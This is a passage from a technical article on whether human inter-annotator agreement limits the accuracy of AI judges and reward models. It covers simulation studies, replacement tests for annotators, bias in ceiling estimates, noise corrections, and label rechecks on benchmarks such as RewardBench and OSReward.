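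Richie and colleagues isolate the effect of noise with simulations. In their first experiment, each item is a single number drawn from a normal distribution, and two annotators label it positive with a probability that rises with the number. Each annotator labels half of the 1,000 training items, and both label the same 100 test items. A logistic regression learns from the training labels and predicts the test labels. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 was 0.67 against the annotators, while the annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

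The formulas above reproduce these results. Because the two labels are equally common, kappa between two annotators is $2A - 1$, or $E[d^2]$, and the best possible kappa against one annotator is $E[d]$. In this simulation, these values are 0.17 and 0.35, so the model had reached the ceiling, which is about twice the kappa between annotators.

Their second experiment makes the task harder for the model. The annotators can have different thresholds for a positive label and can be more or less consistent. The model may lack a second variable that the annotators use, and its predictions may be as noisy as their labels. The model's average F1 fell below the annotators' in only eight of the 54 combinations of these conditions. It lacked the second variable in all eight, and its predictions were also noisy in seven. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent and shared the same threshold,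 so they agreed largely because both used information that the model didn't have. An AI judge could be in that position if it sees a summary but not the article that the raters read.

Not all of the other 46 combinations are clear wins for the model. In three of them, the model had all the information the annotators had and was just as noisy, so it was equivalent to a third annotator and any real difference should be close to zero. The model's lead grew when the two annotators used different thresholds, because the model learned a threshold between theirs and was therefore closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

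The belief that agreement is a ceiling may have survived because agreement does predict performance. In the first experiment, the two correlated at 0.48 across repetitions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that models that predict individual annotators' ratings make larger errors on annotators who disagree more with everyone else. For decades, most models also lacked much of the information that people use, so they scored below agreement anyway.

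### Testing a judge against a consensus and people against each other

An evaluator can beat human agreement, but this shows that it is better than a person only if both are tested in the same way. Researchers often compare the evaluator with a consensus of several raters, which has less noise than a single rater's judgments, but compare the raters with one another.

In the opening case, the majority vote of three raters is right on 89.6% of pairs. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs, the same as a single rater, agrees with this majority on 74% if its errors are independent of the raters' errors. Because two raters agree with each other on only 68% of pairs, the judge seems better than a single rater, although it is equally accurate. A judge that is right on only 73% of pairs would agree with the majority on 68% and seem to be at human level.

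In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 practicing managers rated AI-written decisions for ten business scenarios on four criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same decisions. Claude's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average, while pairs of managers correlated at only 0.158 on average. The paper concludes that Claude follows the managers' collective opinion more consistently than any one manager agrees with another.

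Averaging alone explains much of this gap. If Spearman correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones here, the leave-one-out formula predicts that a typical manager would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. Under the same assumption, the judge would correlate at about 0.33 with a single manager. The judge's correlation is therefore about twice a manager's, both when each is compared with an average (0.72 and 0.34) and when each is compared with a single manager (0.33 and 0.16). The ratio is four and a half in the published figures, which compare the judge with an average (0.72) but the managers with each other (0.16).

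So the judge probably does follow the consensus better than a typical manager, but the evidence is limited to 40 observations from ten scenarios. At least one pair of managers correlated at 0.88, so the conclusion about "any single expert" is wrong as stated. The managers gave nearly everything high marks, averaging 4.58 out of 5, while the judge averaged 3.53 and came within one point of the managers' average on only 57.5% of ratings.

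### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Human agreement is still a useful baseline, because it shows how well a person would do in the judge's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test that puts the judge and each person through the same comparison. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items:

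1. Leave one annotator out.
2. For each item, measure how well the judge's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the left-out annotator's label does.
3. Compute the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin ε, which allows for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
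5. Repeat for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and pass the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

To compare judges, they average the judge's share from step 3 over all annotators and call the result the average advantage probability. They prove that a judge maximizes it by predicting the annotators' majority vote, or their mean rating if the scale is numerical. The best judge by this measure agrees with people more than a typical person does.

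On MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with language models, GPT-4o beat none of the three experts in the test, even with the margin of 0.2. It had seemed to be at human level judging by agreement rates alone, since it matched the majority label on 68% of items and the experts agreed with each other on 66%. Failing the test doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because each expert had labeled only about 82 items and the test passes a judge only on positive evidence. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

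The 0.2 margin allowed for experts is generous enough that a judge that flips a coin could pass. In the opening case, with three raters, such a judge does at least as well as the left-out rater on 74% of pairs, mostly because of ties, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 92%. The difference of 0.18 is within the margin, so the judge would probably pass if the dataset had several thousand pairs. With 100 pairs it would usually fail for lack of evidence, and with a margin of 0.1 it should fail at any dataset size. GPT-4o's average advantage probability of 0.77 on MT-Bench is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for the annotators.

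*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on how much people disagree. It also works when different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the judge's label, and uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement within the mixed panel to agreement within the all-human panel. A judge passes if the swap increases disagreement by significantly less than 10%.

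They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 49 of those 71 the mixed panel agreed more than the human one. These 49 cases are much broader evidence against the supposed ceiling than the 20 systems from 2017. On restaurant reviews labeled for sentiment, for example, nearly every judge raised alpha from 0.72 to 0.78 or 0.79. Only two of the three pairs of labels in a mixed panel involve the judge, so these judges' agreement with people must have been a little over 0.8.

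One dataset, of images, has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the judges that pass are accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is less informative when people hardly agree, because a judge that answers at random can pass once human alpha falls below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs have a lower alpha.

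### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use human agreement as a norm. Three experts and 54 AI judges scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with a reference answer. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. For each judge that correlated at 0.80 or more with the experts' average score, they computed a human-likeness score:

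$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the experts, and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between experts. Han and colleagues call a judge human-like if $z$ is between −1 and 1 (23 judges) and super-consistent if $z$ is above 1 (four judges). They leave open whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or ignore subtleties that people legitimately disagree about.

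Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is computed from three values. The human mean also changes from judge to judge, which is why a judge with a kappa of 0.780 can have a $z$ of almost zero. GPT-4.5 is classed as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while another model is classed as super-consistent with a slightly lower kappa of 0.804. The highest kappa was 0.813, so even the "super-consistent" judges agreed with the experts barely more than the experts agreed with each other.

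A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the experts would also be expected to have a higher kappa than theirs. A super-consistent judge could become human-like by answering a few more questions at random, but this would make it worse for almost any purpose. The four judges also seem to have room for improvement. If a single expert's scores have a reliability of about 0.80, the average of three experts' scores has a reliability of 0.92, and a perfect evaluator could correlate with that average at 0.96, but the highest correlation among the 54 judges was 0.88.

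## How are accuracy ceilings and corrected accuracies computed from a few labels per item?

Two raters' agreement rate only narrows the ceiling to a range, such as 73% to 84% when they agree on 73% of pairs. The ceiling is the average share of people who side with the majority, so a developer with several labels per item can estimate it directly by counting votes. However, this estimate is badly biased when each item has only three to five votes.

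### Counting votes overstates the ceiling

The plug-in estimate of the accuracy ceiling is the share of votes that went to each item's most popular label, averaged over all items. It is biased upward because whichever label happens to get more votes counts as the majority's choice. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair of responses, so that no evaluator can expect to match more than 50% of labels. Three raters will, on average, all pick the same response on a quarter of the pairs, where the majority's share is 1, and split 2–1 on the rest, where it is 2/3. The plug-in estimate is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%.

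| Raters per pair | Estimate when people are evenly split (true ceiling 50%) | Estimate when 80% prefer one response (true ceiling 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 81.4% |
| 10 | 62% | 80.1% |
| 50 | 56% | 80.0% |

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that for two labels this estimate is never too low on average. The paper works with the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could have, which equals 100% minus the ceiling. With $m$ raters, the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$ on items with a clear majority, but it may shrink only as fast as $1/\sqrt{m}$ on evenly split ones. In the table, ten raters are more than enough for the right-hand column but far too few for the middle one.

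With three raters and two labels, the votes on an item are either unanimous or 2–1, so the plug-in estimate and the agreement rate $A$ both depend only on how often the votes are unanimous. The estimate always equals $(1+A)/2$, so it adds no information beyond $A$. At 73% agreement, the estimate is 86.5%, but the ceiling can't be higher than 84%. At every agreement rate below 100%, the estimate is higher than the ceiling can be.

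No formula removes the bias for every dataset. The expected value of anything computed from $m$ votes on an item is a polynomial in $p$, the share of people who prefer the first response. The ceiling depends on the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which isn't a polynomial. Better estimates therefore need more information or more assumptions.

### Held-out votes and stated probabilities

The bias arises because the same votes decide which response the majority prefers and how large that majority is. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) shows that the bias disappears if a developer knows from a separate source which response most people prefer on each pair. The average share of votes for that response is then an unbiased estimate of the ceiling, even with one vote per pair. On evenly split pairs, this share averages 50%, which is the correct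 ceiling.

Developers rarely know this, but they can use the majority vote of some raters to predict another rater's label. That majority is an evaluator too, so its expected score can't exceed the ceiling. In the opening case, where raters are right 80% of the time, if each pair has five votes, the majority of four raters, with ties broken at random, correctly predicts the fifth rater's label on 74% of pairs. The plug-in estimate is 81%, so the true ceiling of 80% lies between the two estimates. With nine votes per pair, the estimates are 78.0% and 80.3%.

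Raters or an AI judge can also state the probability p that a response is the better one. If these probabilities are accurate, averaging the larger of p and 1 − p across items estimates the ceiling. They often aren't accurate, and the obvious remedy is to calibrate them by adjusting them until responses given a probability of 0.7 are labeled better 70% of the time.

Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated scores can still give the wrong ceiling. If both labels are equally common, a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it implies a ceiling of 50% even when the right label is obvious on every item. They recommend isotonic calibration, which sorts items by score and fits a non-decreasing curve to the human labels, using one label per item. With enough items, this recovers the true ceiling if the original scores put the items in the right order.

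An AI judge's confidence scores are unlikely to meet that condition. If they are calibrated but order the items imperfectly, the method estimates the best accuracy anyone could get from those scores alone, which is below the ceiling for evaluators in general. Ushio and colleagues compared calibration methods without knowing the true ceiling by using FeeBee, a test that adds known amounts of label noise and checks whether the estimate changes as it should. Isotonic calibration did well on most of their six datasets, but beta calibration, another common method, did much worse on several.

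Probabilities can also be misleading when they influence the labels. Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error (the lowest possible error) for accepting or rejecting papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They calibrated the reviewers' average scores on the final decisions and got an estimate between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. But the decision-makers had read the reviews, so these figures measure how often decisions depart from what the scores suggest. They leave out the possibility that different reviewers might have scored the same paper differently and led to a different decision.

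A ceiling also applies only to labels that people produced in the same way. Ishida and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its error was lower than the Bayes error they had estimated from about 50 human labels per image. They suspected overfitting to the test set, but the classifier also beat the limit on newly collected images.

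The better explanation was that the two sets of labels came from different procedures. The original labels began with the search terms used to find the full-size photographs, whereas the 50 raters saw only the shrunken versions and were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues tested the classifier on labels drawn from the 50 raters, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimated limit. For the same reason, votes from crowd workers don't give the ceiling for an expert-labeled test set.

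### A majority vote has a higher ceiling

Many test sets use the majority vote as the reference, which raises the ceiling. In the opening case, the ceiling rises from 80% against one label to 89.6% against a majority of three, 94.2% against a majority of five and 98.0% against a majority of nine. On evenly split pairs, the ceiling stays at 50% no matter how many people vote.

The pattern of disagreement therefore matters more with a majority vote than with a single label. At 73% agreement, the ceiling against a majority of three is 93% if raters are equally likely to err on every pair, but only 73% if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. These two ceilings differ by 20 points, compared with 11 against a single label.

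### Emotion labels and two opposite conclusions

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measures how much the choice of estimator matters when labels are scarce. Its main dataset, GoEmotions, contains texts labeled by an average of 3.4 raters each, who chose from 27 emotions and neutral. Inoshita grouped the labels into seven classes and tested a public classifier, which disagreed with a randomly chosen rater on 38.8% of texts.

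The study reports what it calls reachability, defined as the lowest possible error divided by the classifier's actual error. A value of 1 means that the classifier has reached the ceiling, and 0.4 means that label noise accounts for 40% of its errors. It is a ratio of errors, so it differs from accuracy as a share of the ceiling. The same classifier gets very different values:

| Estimator | Lowest possible error | Ceiling | Reachability |
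|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, after removing estimated rater mistakes | 15.0% | 85.0% | 0.39 |
| Plug-in | about 20% | about 80% | about 0.52 |
| Empirical Bayes | 38.5% | 61.5% | 0.99 |

The classifier's accuracy is 61.2%, which is either 24 points below the ceiling or almost at it. Reachability ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 across all the estimators and both emotion groupings that Inoshita tried.

The low figure of 0.39 is best read as a lower limit. Inoshita split each text's raters into one group for estimating the ceiling and another for scoring the classifier, so that no label was used twice. That usually left two raters for the ceiling, which makes the plug-in bias severe. Removing rater mistakes lowered the estimated error further, but the labels used to score the classifier still contained them.

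The empirical Bayes method estimates the typical patterns of disagreement from many texts and uses them to interpret the few labels on each one. This reduces the bias, but with two labels per text the result depends heavily on the assumed family of patterns. Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible.

The range was narrower on datasets with more labels. Reachability ran from 0.36 to 0.67 on an irony dataset with 4.7 raters per text, and from 0.42 to 0.54 on an emotion dataset with 8.5 raters per text. The additional raters probably explain part of this, but the tasks also differ. The emotion dataset also didn't identify its raters, so Inoshita couldn't remove their mistakes. Existing methods did not solve the problem of scarce labels. When Inoshita treated each GoEmotions label as a separate yes-or-no question, the estimator from Ishida and colleagues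 and a simplified version of the one from Ushio and colleagues both gave the same answer as the plug-in estimate.

Inoshita also reports limits based on Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. It relates the lowest possible error $e$ on an item with $K$ possible labels to the entropy $H$ of people's labels, which measures in bits how unpredictable they are:

$$H \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

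Here $h(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $e$. Suppose people are evenly split between two of seven emotions. The entropy is 1 bit, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of about 15%, but the actual minimum is 50%. The bound is loose because it allows for the votes for anything but the top emotion to be spread over all six others. With two possible labels, the inequality gives the exact error for each item, but with more it is better to use the majority's share directly, as Inoshita does for the main results. Entropy computed from a few votes is also too low on average. If three raters label texts on which people are evenly split between two emotions, the average estimate is 0.69 bits instead of 1.

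### Correcting an accuracy for uniform noise

A ceiling limits the raw score. To estimate how often the evaluator is actually right, a developer needs a model of how labels go wrong. The usual one is uniform noise: each label is right with the same probability $r$ on every item, independently of the other raters and of the evaluator. If the evaluator is right with probability $q$, it matches a label when both are right or, with two options, when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy $M$ and the agreement $A$ between two raters are:

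$$M = qr + (1-q)(1-r) \qquad A = r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

These simplify to $2M-1 = (2q-1)(2r-1)$ and $2A-1 = (2r-1)^2$. Dividing one by the root of the other removes $r$:

$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{M - \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2A-1}}$$

This is the attenuation formula applied to the distance from chance. In the opening case, raters agree on 68% of pairs, so an evaluator that scores 74% has a corrected accuracy of 0.5 + 0.24/0.6 = 90%. The division magnifies sampling error, so a 4-point margin of error in the raw score becomes 6.7 points. If raters agree on only 55% of pairs, the same margin becomes 12.6 points. These margins don't include error in the agreement rate.

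The same approach works for $K$ labels if every wrong label is equally likely. Let $s(x) = (Kx-1)/(K-1)$, which rescales an accuracy or agreement rate so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. Then:

$$s(A) = s(r)^2 \qquad s(M) = s(q)\,s(r) \qquad s(q) = \frac{s(M)}{\sqrt{s(A)}}$$

Measuring from chance also matters when comparing a score with its ceiling. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (Snoek, Jack and colleagues, 2023) tested seven theories about which facial movements express which emotion. It used the theories to predict how people labeled animated faces, and estimated a ceiling from how inconsistently people labeled the same animations. The average AUC was 0.68 and the average ceiling was 0.88. The score is 77% of the ceiling, but random guessing already gets an AUC of 0.5. Measured from chance, the theories covered 0.18 of the possible 0.38,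 or 47%.

If the reference is a majority vote, $r$ must be the majority's accuracy, not a single rater's. In the opening case, a score of 74% against the majority of three raters corrects to about 80%, whereas using a single rater's accuracy would give 90%.

### TripScore

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to an evaluator of AI-written travel plans. The evaluator combines rule-based checks with ratings from a language model, using weights fitted to expert choices. For each of 1,468 pairs of plans, three travel experts picked the better plan or said that neither was satisfactory. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time, and the evaluator scored 60.29%.

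With three options, $s(A)$ is (3 × 0.7169 − 1)/2 = 0.575, and its square root is 0.759. Converting back gives an expert accuracy of 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.759 = 0.839. The evaluator's $s(M)$ is 0.404. Dividing it by 0.759 gives 0.533, which converts to a corrected accuracy of 0.689.

Qu and colleagues then divide 0.689 by 0.839 and report that the evaluator reaches 82.1% of the human ceiling. But 0.839 is the ceiling for a raw score, which measures agreement with one expert, while 0.689 is accuracy against the truth, which can be as high as 1. The ratio actually means that the evaluator is right 82% as often as a single expert.

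The correction also doesn't match how the raw score was measured. The formula assumes one expert's label and three options. The 60.29% comes from comparisons with the majority vote, after excluding pairs without a clear winner, and the evaluator almost always chose one of the two plans. A coin flip would therefore have scored 50%, not 33%. If single experts are right 83.9% of the time under this noise model, the majority vote is right on about 98% of the remaining pairs. The corrected accuracy is then about 61%, less than a percentage point above the raw score.

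Qu and colleagues check their noise model by predicting how often all three experts should agree. Their prediction of 59.4% is close to the observed 59.0%, but quite different models fit just as well. In one such model, all experts agree on 48% of pairs, choose at random between two of the options on 39%, and choose at random among all three on 13%. This reproduces both the 71.7% agreement between two experts and the 59.0% among three, but the ceiling against one expert would be 71.7% instead of 83.9%.

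### The same score can mean 82% or 98%

The choice of noise model can greatly change the corrected accuracy. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs and an evaluator matches one rater's label on 72%. Under uniform noise, the evaluator's corrected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.22/√0.46 = 82%. If instead the raters always agree on the 46% of pairs that have a clear answer and label the other 54% at random, the evaluator matches half of the random labels. Those matches contribute 27 of the 72 points, so the other 45 come from the clear pairs, and the evaluator is right on 45/46 = 98% of them.

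The 82% covers all pairs, while the 98% covers fewer than half. A developer who believes the 82% figure would try to fix an evaluator that is wrong on nearly one pair in five, but would see almost nothing left to fix if they believed the 98% figure instead.

| | Uniform noise | Clear pairs and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters unanimous | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Five raters unanimous | 42% | 49% |
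| Ceiling against one label | 84% | 73% |
| Evaluator agrees with the majority on pairs split 2–1 | 72% | 50% |
| Corrected accuracy | 82% of all pairs | 98% of clear pairs |

Three votes per pair aren't enough by themselves to distinguish the models, but five are. With only three, the developer can check how often the evaluator agrees with the majority on pairs that split 2–1. If all of those pairs are coin flips, no evaluator can expect to agree more than half the time, so a score well above 50% rules out the coin-flip model. A score near 50% is less informative, because the evaluator may fail on pairs that people also find difficult.

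### Testing for superhuman accuracy without a noise model

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* proposes a test that uses only bounds to judge whether a classifier is more accurate than the average annotator when nobody knows the right answers. The test compares a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy with an upper bound on the annotators' accuracy. The lower bound is the classifier's measured agreement with the reference, usually a majority vote, and the upper bound is the square root of the annotators' average agreement with each other.

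The lower bound assumes only that when the reference is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one. With two possible labels, this means the classifier must be right on at least half of the items that the reference gets wrong. A classifier that has learned the annotators' shared mistakes can violate this assumption. The upper bound again assumes that annotators' correct answers are not negatively correlated.

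The paper checks these assumptions on images with known answers, where ten people and two models had to find the most common color or shape. Both assumptions held. For example, when one person was right about a shape, another was right 59% of the time, compared with 54% overall. Counting shapes is very different from judging sentiment, so the paper recommends collecting a small set of known correct labels for each new task.

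A classifier passes if its lower bound $L$ exceeds the annotators' upper bound $U$. To allow for a finite test set of $N$ items, the test chooses margins $t_l$ and $t_u$ that use up the gap between the bounds, and computes a confidence:

$$L - t_l = \sqrt{U^2 + t_u} \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - e^{-2Nt_l^2} - e^{-2Nt_u^2}$$

On SNLI, a set of 10,000 sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, the model SemBERT scored 0.919 against an upper bound of 0.879 for the annotators, with a confidence of 0.9999. On a sentiment test with 1,821 sentences, StructBERT scored 0.971 against a bound of 0.939, but the smaller test set reduced the confidence to 0.62.

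These upper bounds are tighter than the one the paper proves because they leave out each annotator's perfect agreement with herself. The proven bounds are 0.904 for SNLI and 0.960 for the sentiment test. Both models still exceed them, but SemBERT's confidence drops to about 0.71, and the formula gives StructBERT a negative value, which means no confidence. The tighter bound is reasonable for SNLI because, with five annotators, it is noticeably too low only if their accuracies differ greatly. Even so, exceeding it shows only that a classifier is more accurate than the average individual annotator. A majority vote of the same annotators could still be more accurate.

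## How close to their ceilings are reward models and AI judges?

Papers rarely report a ceiling alongside the accuracy of a reward model or AI judge, but how often people agree with each other gives a range for it. On ordinary preference data, this range is so wide that a typical score could be close to the ceiling or far below it. On benchmarks with carefully checked answers, the ceiling is high enough to show that even the best evaluators make many real mistakes.

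### Preferences that nobody has checked

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites agreement rates for two early datasets. People agreed with 76% of the preferences between summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020. Annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time on the responses to general instructions that Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT in 2022. When annotators choose between two responses, 73% agreement means that the ceiling, the highest possible accuracy against a single annotator's label, is between 73% and 84%.

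The figure for summaries is harder to convert into a ceiling, because it compares people's judgments with labels already in the dataset. If the people who made the labels and the people who checked them were equally careful, the ceiling is between 76% and 86%. If the checkers never made mistakes, the labels are right 76% of the time, so the ceiling is exactly 76%.

The ensemble of AI judges mentioned at the start matched 70% of human preferences between responses to English prompts. If people agreed on those preferences as often as InstructGPT's annotators did, the ensemble would be 3 to 14 points below the ceiling. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority vote on 68% of items, while two experts agreed with each other on 66%. The ceiling for matching the majority vote of three such experts could be anywhere from 66% to about 90%, so GPT-4o could have been at the ceiling, more than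 20 points below it, or anywhere in between.

A reward model at its ceiling cannot improve with more training data. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that each doubling of their training data, up to about 65,000 examples, raised accuracy by 1.1%. The reward models for Meta's Llama 2 were still improving at 2.9 million examples. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that reward models gained 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling on SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safety. All of these reward models were therefore below their ceilings before the last increase in data. A plateau would be weaker evidence that a model had reached its ceiling, because accuracy also stops rising when a model is too small to learn more.

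Noisy training labels don't necessarily keep a reward model from reaching the ceiling. When the same researchers swapped 30% of the labels, reward models kept at least 88% of their best accuracy in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and 79% in the worst. Swapping 30% of the labels in a test set would lower a score of 75% to 60%, or 80% of the original. Random mistakes in training partly cancel out over many examples, but in a test every wrong label counts against an accurate evaluator.

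Ceilings probably differ between datasets. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preferences for helpful and harmless responses, has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, and people agree less often about similar responses. As the researchers swapped more labels, reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence sooner than those trained on UltraFeedback. The researchers take this as a hint that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, so agreement between people doesn't set a ceiling for it.

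### What filtering does to a score

A dataset's creators can raise the ceiling by removing disputed items. In an earlier example, two raters agree on 73% of pairs, and an evaluator matches one rater's label on 72%. Suppose a developer now collects three labels per pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. The result depends on whether raters are equally likely to err on every pair (uniform noise), or always agree on some pairs and guess on the rest:

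| | Uniform noise | Clear pairs and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Share of kept pairs that have no right answer | 0% | 23% |
| Ceiling on the kept pairs | 99% | 89% |
| Evaluator's score before filtering | 72% | 72% |
| Evaluator's score after filtering | 82% | 87% |

Filtering raises the evaluator's score by 10 to 15 points without improving the evaluator. Under uniform noise, the new score is a good estimate of the evaluator's accuracy on all pairs, because filtering removes nearly all the wrong labels and leaves the mix of pairs unchanged. In the other case, where some pairs have no right answer, filtering changes the mix, so the score describes a different set of pairs. Some pairs without a right answer still survive, because three people who guess will all give the same answer a quarter of the time. Having three new people label the surviving pairs, and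 again keeping only the unanimous ones, would reduce the share without a right answer from 23% to about 7%.

Filtering also removes a task that the evaluator may face in practice. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, note that one of their training datasets, HelpSteer2-Preference, leaves out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart, because the usual way of training on two-way choices doesn't allow for ties. A test with the same exclusion can't show whether a reward model gives equally good responses similar scores or rewards differences that people don't care about.

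### Rechecking RewardBench

RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, contains 2,985 pairs of responses in four categories, and its score is the average accuracy across the categories. Its labels are easier to check than most preferences, partly because many of its pairs test whether code or mathematics is correct. Ahrabian and colleagues used it to compare reward models built from 40 language models of up to about 10 billion parameters. To check its labels, they sampled 50 pairs from those that their ten best reward models most often got wrong, and had three doctoral students in natural language processing label each one. The students' majority vote matched the benchmark's label on 49 of the 50 pairs.

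This is a demanding check, because wrong labels should be most common where good models disagree with the benchmark. But with only 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the share of wrong labels on such pairs extends up to about 11%. If pairs this hard make up a tenth of the benchmark and the other labels are right, the overall ceiling is still about 99%. The best of the 40 reward models trained to predict ratings scored 88.1%, so nearly all of its shortfall comes from its own errors.

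The gap is larger in the Chat Hard category, where the best of these models scored 75.4%. Even if 11% of the labels in that category were wrong, the ceiling would be 89%, almost 14 points above that score. Ten of the 40 models scored below 50%, and the lowest scored 31.6%. Random label errors can move an accurate evaluator's score towards 50% but not below it, so these models must systematically prefer the worse response on many pairs.

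The check can't find wrong labels that the reward models reproduce, because those pairs never enter the sample. These shared errors raise the models' scores, so their true accuracy could be lower than reported.

We can't apply this ceiling to RewardBench 2, because the six AI judges that scored between 69% and 87% there were tested on different items. Establishing how much of the remaining 13 to 31 points is judge error would require rechecking a sample of that benchmark's labels.

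### How OSReward's labels were checked

The best judge on *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 89.7% at deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. How much of the other 10.3% is judge error depends on how accurate the labels are. Six computer science graduate students produced the first round of labels, with three labeling each of 1,128 runs. They read every screenshot, thought and action, and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time on average.

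The paper also reports a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. With two labels, chance disagreement is at most 50%, so 83.3% agreement gives an ordinary alpha of at most about 0.67. The calibration must therefore have raised alpha considerably, and the plain agreement rate is safer to use.

Against one annotator's label, 83.3% agreement implies a ceiling between 83% and 91%. With such labels, a score of 89.7% could have been close to that ceiling, but the researchers sent the 282 disputed runs to two senior reviewers, who examined each run together and decided its label. The researchers discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019. While choosing runs for a harder subset, they also re-examined 373 candidates, most of which the annotators had disagreed about, and corrected 18 labels.

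Those 18 corrections are 5% of the re-examined runs and 1.8% of the whole benchmark. Because the review concentrated on disputed runs, the remaining labels should contain fewer errors, unless all three annotators often made the same mistakes. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every run, only about 0.1% of the unanimous labels would be wrong.

Agreement between the judges provides another check, because good judges should usually disagree with a wrong label together. The top judges have a kappa of about 0.71 with each other, which corresponds to agreeing on about 86% of runs. If each disagrees with the labels on about 10% of runs, two of them both disagree with the label on only about 3%. Wrong labels could then account for at most about a third of the best judge's apparent errors, which puts the ceiling at roughly 96% or higher. This estimate would miss label errors that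 the judges share.

The paper also reports that on 99% of runs, at least one judge in a pool gave the same verdict as the label. This doesn't show that the labels are correct, because with only two possible verdicts, a pool containing one very lenient judge and one very strict judge would match nearly any set of labels, including random ones.

A judge could also fall short because it sees less than the annotators did. The judges read the full text of each run but, by default, see only the last five screenshots. When the researchers varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen, accuracy changed by two or three points with no trend, so missing screenshots don't seem to explain much of the shortfall. In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task as finished. Random label errors wouldn't produce such a one-sided pattern. An overly strict labeling rule could, but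 the judges were given the same rule as the annotators, which counts an answer as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or verify it on the computer.

On the harder subset of 284 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%. A judge that always answered "failed" would get the same score, because 70% of these runs are failures. Senior reviewers confirmed every label in the subset. Even if 5% of the labels are still wrong, the best judge is about 25 points below the ceiling.

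New annotators would probably be right more often on these runs than the original three were, so the original annotators' disagreement doesn't excuse this score. The researchers picked these runs because the three annotators had split 2–1. At most two of them could be right on each run, so their average accuracy was no more than 67%. Under uniform noise, new annotators would be right about 91% of the time.

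The best judge's published score of 89.7% covers only runs that people can settle, but a judge in use has to return a verdict on the others too. If the 109 discarded runs had no clear verdict, any judge would match a person's label on half of them, and the best judge's score on all 1,128 runs would be about 86%.

*OSReward* also asks judges to grade successful runs for efficiency and for unwanted side effects. The best judge's average recall across the possible grades is only in the low sixties. We can't attribute this drop to the judges without knowing how well people agree on the grades, and the 83.3% covers only the verdict of success or failure.

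The accuracies, reported by the sources, can be set beside the ceilings, which are calculated here from the human data:

| Test and evaluator | Labels behind the reference | Human agreement (reported) | Ceiling (computed) | Accuracy (reported) |
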